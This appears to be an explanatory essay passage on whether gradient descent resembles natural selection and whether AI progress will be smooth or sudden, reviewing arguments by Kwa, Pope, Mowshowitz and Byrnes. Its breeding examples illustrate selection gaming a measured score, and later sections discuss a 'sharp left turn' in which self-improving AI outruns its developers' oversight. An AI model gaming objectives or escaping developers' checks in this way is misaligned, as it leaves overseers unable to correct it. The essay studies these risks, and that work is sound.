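The clearest argument for a difference in kind is that backpropagation shows which small changes will help before anyone tries them. *Genes did misalignment first* notes that natural selection makes no estimate at all and is simply the result of unequal reproduction. Evolution strategies (ES) are hard to place on either side of this distinction. With enough altered copies of a model, ES can estimate the gradient almost exactly, and Dailey and colleagues found that it can improve a model even when every copy is worse than the original.

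A gradient adds almost no foresight, because it predicts the effect of the next small step but not where a thousand steps will lead. *Optimisation*, an essay on selection and prediction, separates processes that keep whatever worked from processes that forecast how to reach a result. It puts gradient descent in the first group, with bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics. One commenter objected that gradient descent has no population and no competition. Another answered that gradient descent and evolution both make local changes with little foresight. Both commenters can be right, because they use different criteria.

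How much information each trial provides depends partly on the task. Backpropagation has a large advantage when a model predicts text. But when the only feedback is a pass or a fail, a policy-gradient method receives no more information about the result than evolution strategies (ES) do, and the gradient helps only by assigning credit for the result to individual weights.

Most other differences come from training a network instead of breeding organisms. Thomas Kwa lists several that favour AI developers. Weights affect behaviour more directly than genes do, and they vary continuously, while natural selection chooses between distinct versions of a gene. Training can also update a network after a short episode instead of a whole generation, and it can combine information from many episodes. These advantages also apply to evolution strategies (ES), although ES combines results less efficiently.

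*Genes did misalignment first* describes recombination as the biggest difference between gradient descent and natural selection. Gradient descent works on a single set of weights, so it has nothing to recombine. Genetic algorithms can include recombination, so evolutionary search can share this mechanism with natural selection.

Optimising for a chosen objective does not require a gradient either. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, compares training to breeding dogs. Breeders choose which behaviour to reward, as developers choose the training text and rewards. Dogs have become calmer and friendlier towards people than wolves, even though breeders had to wait for useful variation to appear. On this view, gradient descent should do better than breeding because it can correct unwanted behaviour more directly.

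Choosing the objective does not guarantee the intended result, because selection can raise the measured score in unintended ways. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* gives two examples from selective breeding. When researchers selected insects for living in smaller groups, the insects began eating larvae instead of having fewer young. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay fewer.

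Kwa's critics also argue that repeating a crude process more often does not make it precise, and that a flawed score stays flawed however quickly a network learns from it. But speed helps developers notice and correct mistakes. If a model behaves badly, they can add training examples and retrain it, while a breeder might need dozens of generations to make a similar correction.

### Smooth or sudden progress

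Even a difference in kind between gradient training and natural selection would not settle whether AI progress will be smooth or sudden. The analogy's predictive record is one reason for caution. In *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, Kwa lists facts about neural networks that evolution would suggest. Networks can fit their training data too closely, much as species can become too specialised for one habitat. They also lose skills they are no longer trained on, much as species lose structures they no longer use. 1a3orn replies that people drew these parallels after the facts were known, and that the brain is a better guide because it has inspired advances in network design.

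Efficiency alone cannot decide the question either. Suppose two training methods pass through the same levels of ability, but one takes a thousandth as long. If progress is steady with the slower method, it is also steady with the faster one. If the slower method produces a jump, so does the faster one, but a jump that would have lasted 10,000 years lasts 10, which leaves people less time to react.

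Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that the sudden rise of human civilisation is at least slight evidence against gradual AI progress. If civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, he reasons, people would surely have taken that as a sign that AI would progress gradually too. In a comment on this response, Pope clarified that he rejects both using the human leap as evidence for an AI leap and attempts to rescue evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI.

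How much the human case should count depends on how likely Pope's explanation is to be right. If it is right, the human leap is no evidence about AI. Suppose someone is 70% sure of the explanation and thinks that, if it is wrong, the human leap was twice as likely in a world where AI will also leap as in one where it won't. If they started with even odds of an AI leap, they should move to about 57%. The human leap is therefore weak evidence, and it becomes weaker as confidence in the explanation grows.

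Pope accepts that progress could be rapid if AI speeds up AI research, or if it seeks out new training data and quickly learns from it. He expects a smaller jump than the human one, because neither route would suddenly release a learner many orders of magnitude faster than before. Mowshowitz replies that both routes look very much like culture, in which people improve how they teach one another. If many fast copies of an AI could do research as well as people, progress could still accelerate by orders of magnitude within a few years.

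Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy but still expects a sharp left turn. Byrnes argues that lasting progress requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them without limit, whereas Pope's explanation is mostly about passing ideas on. In Byrnes's view, an AI that could also judge ideas reliably and add the good ones to its permanent knowledge could go far beyond what people know.

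Natural selection can filter out a variant only after it has been tried, so it suits problems that allow an enormous number of trials. People also reject many ideas before trying them, because the ideas do not fit together or make sense. In January 2025, Byrnes thought that publicly available models could not yet combine all three abilities to any significant degree, partly because they could not keep what they worked out in a conversation.

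Judging ideas is easier in mathematics, where software can check a proof perfectly. Byrnes was more concerned with subjects such as economics, where no such check exists.

Byrnes replaces the evolutionary analogy with a story in which a designer called Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago, gives them drives that help them survive and reproduce, and then leaves them alone. On returning today, Ev would find contraception, video games and social media, which Ev had not anticipated. The humans in this story change their world through learning alone, without natural selection. An AI that could keep inventing new options for itself might surprise its developers in the same way.

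Byrnes expects the change in AI to happen more gradually than in a single training run, perhaps over a couple of years. Developers can also watch their systems more closely than Ev did. How sudden the change is will depend on whether a new learning method is needed, how much AI speeds up its own development and how long people keep checking its work. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise leave open how language models will gain the depth they lacked in 2024. They think it could come from steady improvement, better training of reasoning models or a new design that closes the gap overnight.
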